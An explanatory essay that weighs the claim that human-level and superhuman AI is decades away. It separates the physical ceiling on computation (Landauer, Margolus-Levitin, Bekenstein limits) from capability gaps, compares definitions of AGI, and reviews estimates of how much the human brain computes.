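# Is human-level and superhuman AI decades away? How to judge the argument from physical limits, computational limits and capability gaps

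## What the argument claims and which target it is about

People have been predicting when machines will match human thinking for about as long as artificial intelligence has been a field, and most of the early dates have passed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind safety plan, cites Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would do any human work within twenty years. In 1970, I. J. Good expected an intelligent machine in 1993, give or take a decade. Current forecasts range from a few years to more than a century.

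Human-level AI is a system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks, which involve thinking rather than moving or handling things. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superhuman AI, usually called superintelligence or ASI, far exceeds people on nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is neither, because it can only play chess.

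### The premises

Some people in the dispute are confident that human-level and superhuman AI is possible but cautious about when it will arrive. The steps of their argument are as follows.

1. Physics and the mathematics of computation limit what any machine can do.
2. The human brain works far below those limits.
3. Engineers can in time turn some of the spare room into better thinking.
4. Therefore superhuman AI is possible.
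5. Today's machine learning falls well short of general human ability.
6. The discoveries and improvements that would close this gap come slowly.
7. Therefore human-level AI may be decades away, and superhuman AI at least as far.

Steps 1 to 4 make a claim about the ceiling, and steps 5 to 7 make a claim about the gap. Step 3 often goes unstated, but it needs its own argument because a vast computer running a poor program is not clever. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind study, points out that brute-force search fails in practically every serious domain, including chess, however much computing power it uses. The gains have come from better search methods.

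The two claims are independent. If physicists found that the brain is already close to the physical limits, superhuman AI would be out of reach, but human-level AI could still arrive next year. If the limits were a billion billion times higher than the brain, machine learning could still stall for a century for lack of one idea. The limits could affect the date of human-level AI only if they were below the human level, and brains show that matter can reach that level.

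Shah and colleagues treat the ceiling on AI capability and the dates as separate assumptions. On the ceiling, they looked for a principled reason why progress should stop at the level of the best people and found none, though they admit this evidence is somewhat anecdotal. On dates, they judge the physical limits so distant that they should make no meaningful difference. The claim about capability gaps doesn't depend on a low ceiling either. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) expects AI to need about twenty more years to take over all remote work. His reasons concern revenue, the supply of computing and the messiness of real jobs. He is not arguing for a low ceiling, since he thinks explosive economic growth is plausible once AI has automated most of the economy.

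Step 6 is the weakest step in the second half of the argument. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this step explicitly. It argues that AGI needs fundamental discoveries, that nobody appears to be on the verge of them, and that they "could easily take many decades". That may be true, but estimating a date requires knowing how quickly the gaps are closing, and a list of things that machines cannot yet do, however long and accurate, doesn't show this.

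The first half of the argument is often confused with a further claim, that practical limits on chips and power will halt progress early. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers (2025), a researcher known for making AI models run on less hardware, starts from the principle that computation is physical and concludes that scaling has a year or two left. But "physical" here covers both the speed of light, which limits every machine that anyone will ever build, and memory costs, chip packaging and budgets, which limit particular companies in particular years. Genewein and colleagues list the two kinds separately. They include the speed of light and the undecidable problems of logic among the fundamental limits, and the cost of further scaling and the shortage of training data among the "frictions".

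Dettmers also holds that human intelligence has hit a physical boundary, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to feed a larger fetal brain as well as her own. If he is right, that limit applies to primates but not to data centres, which draw their energy from a power grid. His case about chips, if it holds, is a reason to expect slow progress and so supports step 6, but it does not lower the limit on how intelligent AI could eventually become.

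### Basic concepts

Most of the work inside an AI system is arithmetic on decimal numbers. One such operation, such as 2.5 × 1.2, is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and FLOP/s is the number a machine does each second. Erdil uses 10^15 FLOP/s as a working figure for one human brain and estimates that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could together do about 4 × 10^21. On these figures, the chips could do about four million times as many FLOP/s as one brain, a difference of between six and seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

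Developers train a machine-learning model instead of writing its rules by hand. They start with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure changes these little by little until the model's outputs fit the training examples. Training compute is the computation used in this process, and inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model. A model that reasons at length before answering uses more inference compute without any extra training.

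Effective compute is computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. For example, twice the hardware, with a method that needs half as many operations, gives four times the effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year better chips give about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms contribute a factor of about 3. Multiplying these gives a yearly growth factor of 11.25 for effective compute, which they round down to ten. They warn that the errors in the three factors compound.

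A scaling law is a fitted rule for how a model's error falls as computation, data and model size grow. In its simplest form,

error = a × C^(−b),

where C is training compute and a and b are constants fitted to earlier models. Take an invented value of 0.1 for b. Ten times the compute then cuts the error by about a fifth, and halving the error takes about a thousand times the compute. Such rules have predicted well over limited ranges, Genewein and colleagues report, though simple versions sometimes break down, and how extra scale turns into new abilities remains unclear. A lower error is not yet a new skill.

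A problem is intractable if a computer could solve it in principle but the computation needed grows too fast with the size of the problem for any real machine. The standard example is finding the shortest delivery route. Thirty stops can be visited in about 2.7 × 10^32 different orders, and at one order per operation, all those Nvidia chips would need some two thousand years to try every one. Cleverer methods handle thirty stops easily, but no known method stays fast on every map as the number of stops grows. The hardest map of a given size is called the worst case. It may be rare, and a dispatcher is usually content with a route that is nearly the shortest.

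A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 the evaluation organisation METR gave a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, meaning that the model succeeded at about four in five software tasks of that length. A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test, and it can greatly affect the score. In 2024 Dettmers worked with a small model that solved practically none of the bug-fixing problems in a test called SWE-bench. When he added software that matched misspelt function names to real ones and closed unfinished commands, the same model's score rose to 14%. He says later open models mostly get such commands right without this help.

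A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given level of skill. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives the example of people who learn to drive in a few dozen hours. Continual learning means gaining lasting skills and knowledge while in use, after training has ended, as a new employee does in the first months of a job. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training can consult notes about yesterday's work, but that work doesn't change the model itself.

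### Choosing a target

"Decades away" means little until someone says what is decades away. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task came 69 years before the median date for the full automation of labour. A comparison of forecasts therefore has to start with definitions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues add that definitions do not explain everything, since people who share a definition and the same data still disagree widely.

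Genewein and colleagues set their lower bar at the median person on most cognitive tasks. Their upper bar is superintelligence, which they define as outperforming large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. As a yardstick, they suggest tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The machine should also be at least ten times faster. A system that only equalled human experts in all areas would fall between the two bars, and so might one that was superhuman in the ordinary sense of far exceeding any individual.

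Erdil's target is the full automation of remote work, which depends on what AI does in the economy rather than only on what it is able to do. AI has to take over all the work in jobs that people can do from home, which account for about 46% of American wages by the estimate he uses. If a system could do every remote job but the world had too few chips to run it at that scale, his target would not be met.

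The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of specialists and people with strong forecasting records, defines the target most exactly. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

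Dettmers objects that people who predict AGI within a few years leave out physical tasks and the resources a system would consume. He insists that a machine that can do everything humans can do must include robots that do economically meaningful work. The institute's cost condition partly addresses his objection about resources.

A hypothetical system runs in a data centre and works through text, speech and a computer screen. It handles most everyday thinking as well as a typical adult and learns new skills at a reasonable pace. In office jobs it performs as well as an average professional but costs twice the wage, and it fails at projects that take months.

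| Target | What a system must match or beat | The imagined system |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, Genewein and colleagues | The median person on most cognitive tasks | Passes |
| Superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues | Large groups of experts on virtually all tasks | Fails |
| Automation of remote work, Erdil | Everyone who now works remotely, in practice and at full scale | Fails on long projects |
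| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | Fails on skill, passes on cost |
| AGI, Dettmers | People at all their tasks, physical work included | Fails for want of a body |

Small changes to the system can change the verdicts. If it performed at the 95th percentile on every office task, including long projects, but cost eight times the human wage, it would miss the institute's bar only because of its price. If it were cheap, plentiful and merely average in every remote job, it could meet Erdil's bar but not the institute's. No change to the software would give the system the hardware it needs for manual work.

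Some researchers would stop using human intelligence as the yardstick for AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes human intelligence as a bundle of specialised abilities shaped by evolution rather than the natural measure of machines, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to important new tasks. This is sensible to measure and relevant to the capability gap, but it doesn't provide the threshold needed to claim that something is decades away.

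The bar that fits the argument best is the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks, because the argument is about general human ability, which most people have without being top professionals. There is also good precedent for leaving out the body. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) does this to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs, though its reference point is a well-educated person, and it distinguishes human-level AI from "economy-level" AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the scheme of levels behind DeepMind's bar makes the same choice. In that scheme, physical skills add to a system's generality but aren't required for it, while metacognitive abilities, such as knowing when to ask for help, are. These abilities include learning new skills, so a model that has serious trouble learning could fail to meet even this modest bar.

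With this choice of target, a shortage of capable robots or the slowness of firms to replace their staff is not evidence that human-level AI is decades away. The institute's median date of 2050 is for a harder target, a machine that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every office occupation, and it assumes that such a machine arrives before 2100. That machine would almost certainly have passed the median person already, so 2050 is only a latest date for human-level AI on the same assumption.

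## Calculating the limits that physics sets on computation

Physical laws limit how little energy a computer can use, how fast it can run, how much it can store and how quickly its parts can exchange signals. Each limit follows from a few constants of nature. The calculations count elementary operations on single bits (zeros and ones). One FLOP often takes thousands of these operations, so the same limit is a few orders of magnitude lower when expressed in FLOP.

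### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit gives off at least this much heat, in joules:

kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, this Landauer limit is 2.85 × 10^−21 joules, according to Markov's 2014 review, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*. One watt can therefore power at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures a second.

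Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* starts from the basic laws of motion, under which two different states of a closed system never merge into one. Erasing a bit turns both a 0 and a 1 into 0, so the difference between them must survive somewhere else. If it has moved to another bit in the computer, no information has been lost. If it has passed into the random motion of molecules, the number of ways those molecules might be arranged has doubled. Their entropy, which measures the number of possible arrangements on a logarithmic scale, has therefore risen by k ln 2. Multiplying that by the temperature gives the heat released.

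Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012. Cooling the computer lowers the minimum energy, to about 4 × 10^−23 joules per bit at 4 kelvin. But a refrigerator in a warm room uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves, so there is a net saving only where the surroundings are cold too, as in deep space.

### Computing without erasing

In the 1950s John von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. Landauer's result applies only to operations that lose information. The operation NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, so in principle it need not give off any heat. The operation AND gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, so AND loses information about its inputs and must give off heat.

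Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done with reversible operations, which are operations that can be undone, such as NOT. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs. The first two pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if both of them are 1. If the third input starts at 0, it comes out as the AND of the other two. Running the gate again restores the original inputs, so no information is lost. Such a gate can draw energy from a battery, use it and return it.

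A machine that never erases anything needs more memory, because its intermediate results accumulate. Bennett proposed running the program forwards, copying the answer and then running the program backwards, which returns the memory to its starting state.

Reversible computing loosens the Landauer limit by removing any fixed minimum energy per operation, but reversible computers still use energy. Parts fail and signals pick up noise, and a machine that corrects the resulting errors must erase the wrong bits, which dissipates at least kT ln 2 per bit. Krauss and Starkman add in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that anything that thinks also gives off heat when it observes the world. Its memory is finite, so it must eventually use energy to erase old contents and make room for new ones.

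Practical results have been modest. Markov describes superconducting circuits at 4 kelvin that use less energy per operation than the Landauer limit, but they apparently do not scale up. He thinks reversible logic would do little for conventional chips because 30 to 60% of their energy goes into wires and the amplifiers along them.

### Energy and speed

Quantum theory ties energy to frequency through Planck's constant h, which is 6.63 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. An energy E corresponds to E/h cycles per second. If handling one bit takes at least one cycle, a machine with energy E can handle at most E/h bits per second. A mass m contains an energy of mc², where c is the speed of light, so the maximum is

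mc²/h

or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for one kilogram. Hans Bremermann proposed this limit in the 1960s. Critics objected that he had misread the quantum relation between energy and time, as Lloyd reports, but later work put a similar number on firmer ground.

Margolus and Levitin did that work in 1998, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*. They asked how soon a physical system can reach a state completely distinguishable from its present one, as a bit must when it flips. Earlier bounds depended on the spread of the system's energy, which can be enormous even when the average is modest, so they set no speed limit for a given average energy. Margolus and Levitin found a bound that depends only on the average energy E, measured from the lowest energy the system can have.

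Their proof is short. A quantum state is a blend of components, each with a definite energy Eₙ and a weight pₙ, and each oscillating at the frequency Eₙ/h. Two sums measure how much the state at time t still overlaps with the starting state:

A = Σ pₙ cos(2πEₙt/h) and B = Σ pₙ sin(2πEₙt/h)

At the start A is 1 and B is 0. The new state is completely distinguishable from the old one only when both sums are 0. For any x from 0 upwards, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every component and adding up the results gives

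A ≥ 1 − 4Et/h − (2/π)B

Setting A and B to 0 leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, and therefore

t ≥ h/4E

A system that swings back and forth between two states can reach this speed. One that runs through a long series of different states, as a computer does, can reach at most half of it, or 2E/h changes per second. Each extra joule therefore adds at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second. Noise lowers the attainable speed further. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all the systems that can reach the bound, and they never include a system so noisy that none of its possible states can be ruled out.

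In 2000 Lloyd applied the bound to an imaginary laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He counted all of its mass as usable energy, about 9 × 10^16 joules, and used the faster rate, 4E/h, which gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. This is exactly four times Bremermann's figure. The rate for long series would give 2.7 × 10^50.

Splitting a fixed amount of energy among many processors doesn't raise the total number of operations per second. If a thousand gates share the energy equally, each runs a thousand times more slowly than one gate with all of it.

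Nobody could use such a laptop. To use all its energy for computation, it would have to turn its matter into radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees, and Lloyd compares the contents of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. It would overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, it would need 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun emits.

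Lloyd also estimated a limit for matter that stays intact. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and ordinary electrical forces flipped each bit 10^15 times a second, the total would be 10^40 operations per second. This is ten orders of magnitude below the headline figure and a more sensible ceiling, though it still assumes control over every nucleus.

### Memory and distance

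Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on storage from the physics of black holes. A black hole has entropy, in proportion to its surface area. If a small box could hold an unlimited amount of information, dropping it into a black hole would destroy more entropy than the hole gained, which would break the second law of thermodynamics. A region of radius R with total energy E can therefore hold at most

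4π²RE/(hc ln 2)

bits. For one kilogram in a sphere of one litre, this comes to about 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

Lloyd obtained a lower figure by considering what could actually fill the litre. If all the energy became light, it could store 2.1 × 10^31 bits, and he found that adding other kinds of particle would hardly change the result. This is nearly eleven orders of magnitude below Bekenstein's bound. Only a black hole reaches the bound, and a one-kilogram black hole is so small that it would store just 3.8 × 10^16 bits.

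Storage may be easier than speed to push towards its limit. Storing one bit per nucleus would give about 10^25 bits per kilogram, and small quantum computers already stored single bits on single nuclei when Lloyd wrote. But reading 10^23 bits one after another, at a trillion bits per second, would take more than three thousand years.

A signal takes at least d/c seconds to cross a distance d, where c is the speed of light. For ten centimetres, roughly the width of Lloyd's laptop, this is a third of a nanosecond. Each of the laptop's bits would flip about ten billion times in that interval, so most of its parts would have to work without waiting for signals from the other side. The delay also affects real machines. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to cross a data centre one kilometre wide, during which a three-gigahertz chip completes about ten thousand clock cycles. Adding hardware therefore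 helps much more with work that divides into independent pieces than with a long chain of steps in which each depends on the last.

### How many years of growth are left

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, and with it computing power, doubles every eighteen months to two years. Lloyd estimated that the laptops of his day performed 10^10 operations per second, forty orders of magnitude fewer than his ultimate laptop. He wrote that closing that gap would take 250 years at the rate of Moore's law, and he thought the trend highly unlikely to last that long.

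Shah and colleagues take this to mean that Moore's law would end in 2250, with a doubling every eighteen months. Lloyd does give the figure of 250 years, but he describes Moore's law as a doubling every two years. Forty orders of magnitude are about 133 doublings, which would take 266 years at Lloyd's rate but only about 200 at eighteen months each. The faster rate would move the end date to about 2200.

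In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculated how much information a civilisation could ever process. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, distant matter will eventually move out of reach, and a civilisation sending out machines at close to the speed of light could bring home at most 3.5 × 10^67 joules. The accelerating expansion also fills space with faint radiation at around 3 × 10^−30 kelvin, and cooling a computer below that temperature takes a constant supply of energy. Dividing the total energy by kT ln 2 at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits, the most that anyone could process at home in the whole future. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculated a similar limit for the past of no more than 10^120 operations since the universe began.

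Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot last more than 600 years. That is 400 doublings of eighteen months each, which would turn a single bit into about 2.6 × 10^120. A single machine that started at 10^10 operations per second would use up the supply sooner, after about 510 years. Reversible computing might make the supply last longer, since the calculation assumes that every bit takes kT ln 2 of energy, but observation and erasure would still use energy.

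The Landauer limit is far closer than any of these. A chip at the top of the range in Markov's review uses 100 watts and has a billion gates. If each gate switched three billion times a second, each switch would use about 3 × 10^−17 joules, or about 12,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. Real gates switch less often, so the true gap was probably wider.

| Limit | Starting point | Room for growth | Years, doubling every 18 months | Years, doubling every 2 years |
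|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit at room temperature | A chip of 2014 | About 10^4 | 20 | 27 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | A laptop of 2000 | 10^30 | 150 | 200 |
| One kilogram turned wholly into energy | A laptop of 2000 | 10^40 | 200 | 266 |
| All the energy a civilisation could collect | A single bit | 10^120 | 600 | 800 |

The top row covers energy per operation, and the other rows cover the amount of computing. Conventional chips would reach the Landauer limit between the mid-2030s and the early 2040s if they had kept halving their energy use on schedule, but they have not. Markov dates the breakdown of the old rule, under which smaller transistors used proportionally less power, to about 2004. Reaching the limit would end one cheap source of growth in computing, but growth could continue because operators could still add power stations and engineers could turn to colder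 or reversible machines.

### Why the bounds are loose

A bound is tight if some machine can reach it, and loose if even the best possible machine would fall far short. The relation between energy and time is tight for a single bit. Lloyd notes that simple quantum computers already flip bits as fast as their tiny energies allow. His laptop figure is loose because it treats all the energy in a kilogram of matter as available for logic. In a real machine, nearly all of that energy stays in the mass of its particles, and billions of electrons represent one bit because redundancy makes the machine reliable.

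Accounting for neglected physics usually lowers a limit of this kind. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* includes gravity and tightens Lloyd's bound by three orders of magnitude for parallel work and nine for serial work. For the machine with one bit per nucleus, the limit falls only from 10^40 to 10^39 operations per second. These corrections are small when measured in years, because a factor of ten is only about 3.3 doublings. Lowering the limit by three orders of magnitude brings the end of Moore's law forward by fifteen to twenty years, out of two centuries or more.

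Engineers have got past some limits, even though the physics behind them was correct, by finding a way round an assumption. Markov's example is the rule that a lens cannot focus light to a spot much smaller than the light's wavelength. Chipmakers used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which should have stopped them at features of about 69 nanometres. They got down to 22 nanometres by distorting the stencils in advance so that the blurred image came out right, and further techniques took them to 14.

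Lower bounds on energy can be just as loose. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Perrier that uses Landauer's principle to derive lower bounds on the energy that intelligence requires. A rough calculation shows how small such a bound can be. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP could be feasible by 2030. Suppose that each operation combines two 32-bit numbers into one and so loses 32 bits. At room temperature, the Landauer limit for the whole run is about 1.8 × 10^10 joules, which a one-gigawatt power station delivers in eighteen seconds. The actual run would use the station's full output for months. Almost all of that energy use comes from how present chips work rather than from the laws of physics.

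### Two ways to misread a distant ceiling

A physical limit shows only what is not ruled out, so we can't infer from forty orders of magnitude of spare room that machines will use it. Light travels about a million times faster than an airliner, but airliners still cruise at roughly the speed they did in the 1960s. Lloyd called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and Markov recalls that industry forecasts once put processors at 10 gigahertz for a generation of chips that in practice ran at 3 to 4.

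Operations per second also do not translate directly into abilities. Genewein and colleagues list the Landauer, Bremermann and Bekenstein limits among the constraints on superintelligence, but acknowledge that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a superintelligence could stop people ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

Exponential growth in computing must end, but it need not end soon. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, accepts that physics probably rules out infinite progress in a finite time, but thinks Moore's law could continue for many more decades before computers become as good as matter allows. He adds that engineering difficulties might stop it well before then.

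Economic models can include a physical limit without making either mistake. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects growth, makes improvements in hardware and software slow down as they approach their theoretical limits. Under the simplest such rule, the growth rate falls by the fraction of the limit already reached, so a technology at a millionth of its limit loses a millionth of its growth rate. At 10^−30 of the limit, the effect is far too small to measure. A slowdown within the next few decades would have to come from a much nearer constraint, such as the energy cost of conventional chips, the supply of electricity or a shortage of ideas.

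## Estimating what the brain computes and how much room lies above it

How far the human brain lies below the physical limits depends on how much it computes, which nobody can measure directly. The brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic, so a figure in FLOP/s describes a computer that could do the brain's work. Published estimates run from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations a second.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed these estimates for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than thirty experts. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The count shows how many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer. He doesn't estimate how hard it would be to write or train the program a computer would need to match the brain.

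### Counting synapses and spikes

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a fibre, the axon, to junctions called synapses, where it raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron. The most common way to estimate the brain's computation is to multiply the number of synapses by how often a spike reaches each one and by the number of operations a computer needs to reproduce the effect of one spike.

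Carlsmith assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second. In the simplest model, each arrival takes one FLOP, because the computer only has to add the strength of the synapse to the neuron's running total. He allows up to 100 FLOP to cover how a spike's effect builds up and fades, along with complications that nobody has yet identified. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

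Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per neuron per second, which is hard to reconcile with the brain's energy supply. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

A computer must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second, even when nothing has happened. The simplest standard models need 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the currents through the cell's membrane, needs about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10^17 in total. Both totals fall within Carlsmith's range.

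Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and he puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. These are personal judgements, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. He also had little evidence from neuroscience to check them against. Biologists have had a wiring map of the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when he wrote, nobody had turned it into a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

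### How extra detail multiplies the estimate

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 how much computing a faithful copy of a brain would take. Carlsmith reports that their estimates ranged from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most people thought a copy would need a level of detail between individual spikes (10^18 FLOP/s) and the cell's chemistry (10^25 FLOP/s). The workshop presumably attracted people who took emulation seriously. More importantly, human-level AI only has to do what the brain does and doesn't have to copy how it works.

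Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, arrived at about 10^21 FLOP/s and used the figure to argue that superhuman AI is unlikely this century. His main reason was a discovery about dendrites, the branching structures through which a neuron receives its signals. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, which amplify signals in neighbouring branches and may or may not set off the whole cell. Dettmers concluded that a single neuron resembles a small image-recognition network more than a simple adding machine. His calculation is

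86 billion neurons × 200 × 10,000 synapses × 5 × 250 branches × 5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^21

The two fives come from assuming that a signal's effects last five simulation steps at the synapse and five in the branch. He called the total a lower bound because it leaves out the proteins and genes that also process information inside the cell.

In *Comments on “The Singularity is Nowhere Near”*, Byrnes (2021) objects to multiplying the number of synapses by the number of branches. Multiplying implies a separate calculation for every synapse-branch pair, although most synapses are nowhere near a given branch. A program could instead calculate each branch's activity and then combine the results. For one neuron, multiplying the two counts gives 2.5 million operations per step, while adding them gives 10,250.

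Byrnes makes two smaller cuts. A program can carry a neuron's current state forward from step to step, so it doesn't need 25 combinations of past steps. It can also skip the many synapses that have received no recent spike. Together these changes lower the total by a factor of about 50,000, to roughly 2 × 10^16, within Carlsmith's range. Byrnes asks readers not to treat that as his own estimate, since he was only testing Dettmers's number. In December 2025 he added that he was more confident in this criticism than ever.

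The factor of 200 is doubtful too. Dettmers gives 200 spikes a second as an average neuron's firing rate, over a hundred times what Lennie's energy calculation allows. Byrnes interprets the factor more generously, as 200 simulation steps a second.

Most of the gap between Dettmers's and Carlsmith's estimates therefore comes from how a program combines the parts of a neuron, and only a little from disagreement about the parts themselves. Dendritic spikes are real, and Carlsmith accepts that some models of them take a lot of compute. Neural networks that imitate single neurons very closely can use between 10^7 and 10^10 FLOP/s per cell. At 10^10, a whole brain would need about as much compute as Dettmers estimates.

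Even then his conclusion wouldn't follow. To show that a computer cannot match the brain, he would need to know the minimum computation any program would need to match it. The computation needed to simulate neurons isn't that minimum, as a comment on Byrnes's essay points out. A total of 10^21 FLOP/s is also within reach, since Erdil estimates that Nvidia's data-centre chips combined could already do about four times as much at the end of 2024.

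Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, uses the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, to show how much extra computation an exact simulation can need. The console ran at about 3 megahertz, but a programmer who wanted to reproduce its circuits perfectly on a PC needed about 3 gigahertz, a thousand times as much. Less exact programs had played the same games well on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. Byrnes expects a program that uses the brain's learning methods to need much less computation than one that imitates its cells, perhaps a hundredth as much, though he admits that he doesn't justify the number. Even without that reduction, he gets at most 10^14 FLOP/s by counting each spike as one FLOP. He therefore considers 10^14 FLOP/s more than enough for an AI that could do science as well as John von Neumann, but nobody has written such a program.

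### Comparing a brain region with a program

Another approach is to pick a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measure the computing involved and scale it up, without going into the details of neurons. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that a program doing the retina's work needs about 10^9 calculations a second, which he scaled up to 10^14 for the whole brain.

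The retina suits this method because scientists know roughly what it does and can control the light entering it and record the spikes it sends out. One fairly simple model in Carlsmith's review predicted the output of retinal cells with a correlation of 80%. The cells' own responses to repeated showings of the same film agreed only at 85 to 90%, so little was left to predict. But some newer network models of retinal cells use far more computation than Moravec's figure of a thousand calculations a second for each of the million or so fibres in the optic nerve.

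The retina may also be unlike the rest of the brain, and nobody knows exactly what larger regions such as the visual cortex are doing, so Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight. They are mainly useful as a check. Ray Kurzweil scaled up a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and got 10^15. Hutter reports that counts of synapses, small simulations and comparisons with speech-recognition programs all give estimates between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s.

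| Estimate | What it counts | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | The retina's job, scaled up | 10^14 |
| Carlsmith | Spikes reaching synapses, at 1 to 100 FLOP each | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 upper estimate | Synaptic events, at 1,000 calculations each | 10^19 |
| Dettmers | Every pairing of synapses, branches and recent time steps | 10^21 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | A copy of the brain, from populations of neurons to single molecules | 10^15 to 10^43 |

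### Setting a bound from the brain's energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit erased, so the most that 20 watts can pay for is

20 ÷ (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures a second

Sandberg published a higher bound of 1.6 × 10^22 in 2016, but he divided by 1.3 × 10^−21 joules, which is less than half the correct value for body temperature.

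If each FLOP erases 5,000 bits, a machine running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1,300 times the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. Comparing the limit on bit erasures directly with 10^15 FLOP/s gives a factor of seven million, but most of that comes from the difference in units, since one 32-bit FLOP takes thousands of bit operations.

A machine also has to move its results around. In the human cortex, sending signals over long distances uses more than twenty times as much energy as computation. If the machine divided its energy the same way, it would have about one watt left for arithmetic.

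| Assumption | Room above a brain of 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| One FLOP erases one bit | 7,000,000 times |
| One FLOP erases 5,000 bits | 1,300 times |
| The same, with twenty parts of the energy spent on communication for every one on computing | 60 times |

The last figure is only as reliable as the estimate of the brain's computation. If the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, the limit would be about 6,000 times higher, and if it performs 10^17, there would be no room above it. Less precise arithmetic would add some room. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers are accurate enough for synapses, and multiplying them takes roughly a tenth as many bit operations as the more precise arithmetic.

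The same calculation raises a difficulty for very high estimates. At 5,000 erasures per FLOP, Dettmers's 10^21 FLOP/s would need about 700 times as much energy as the brain has. His figure could still be right for a simulation, because simulating a physical process on a computer can take far more operations than the process itself performs, but most of those operations would probably be wasted on detail. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, calls the energy bound a serious problem for anyone who thinks the brain needs much more than 10^22 FLOP/s.

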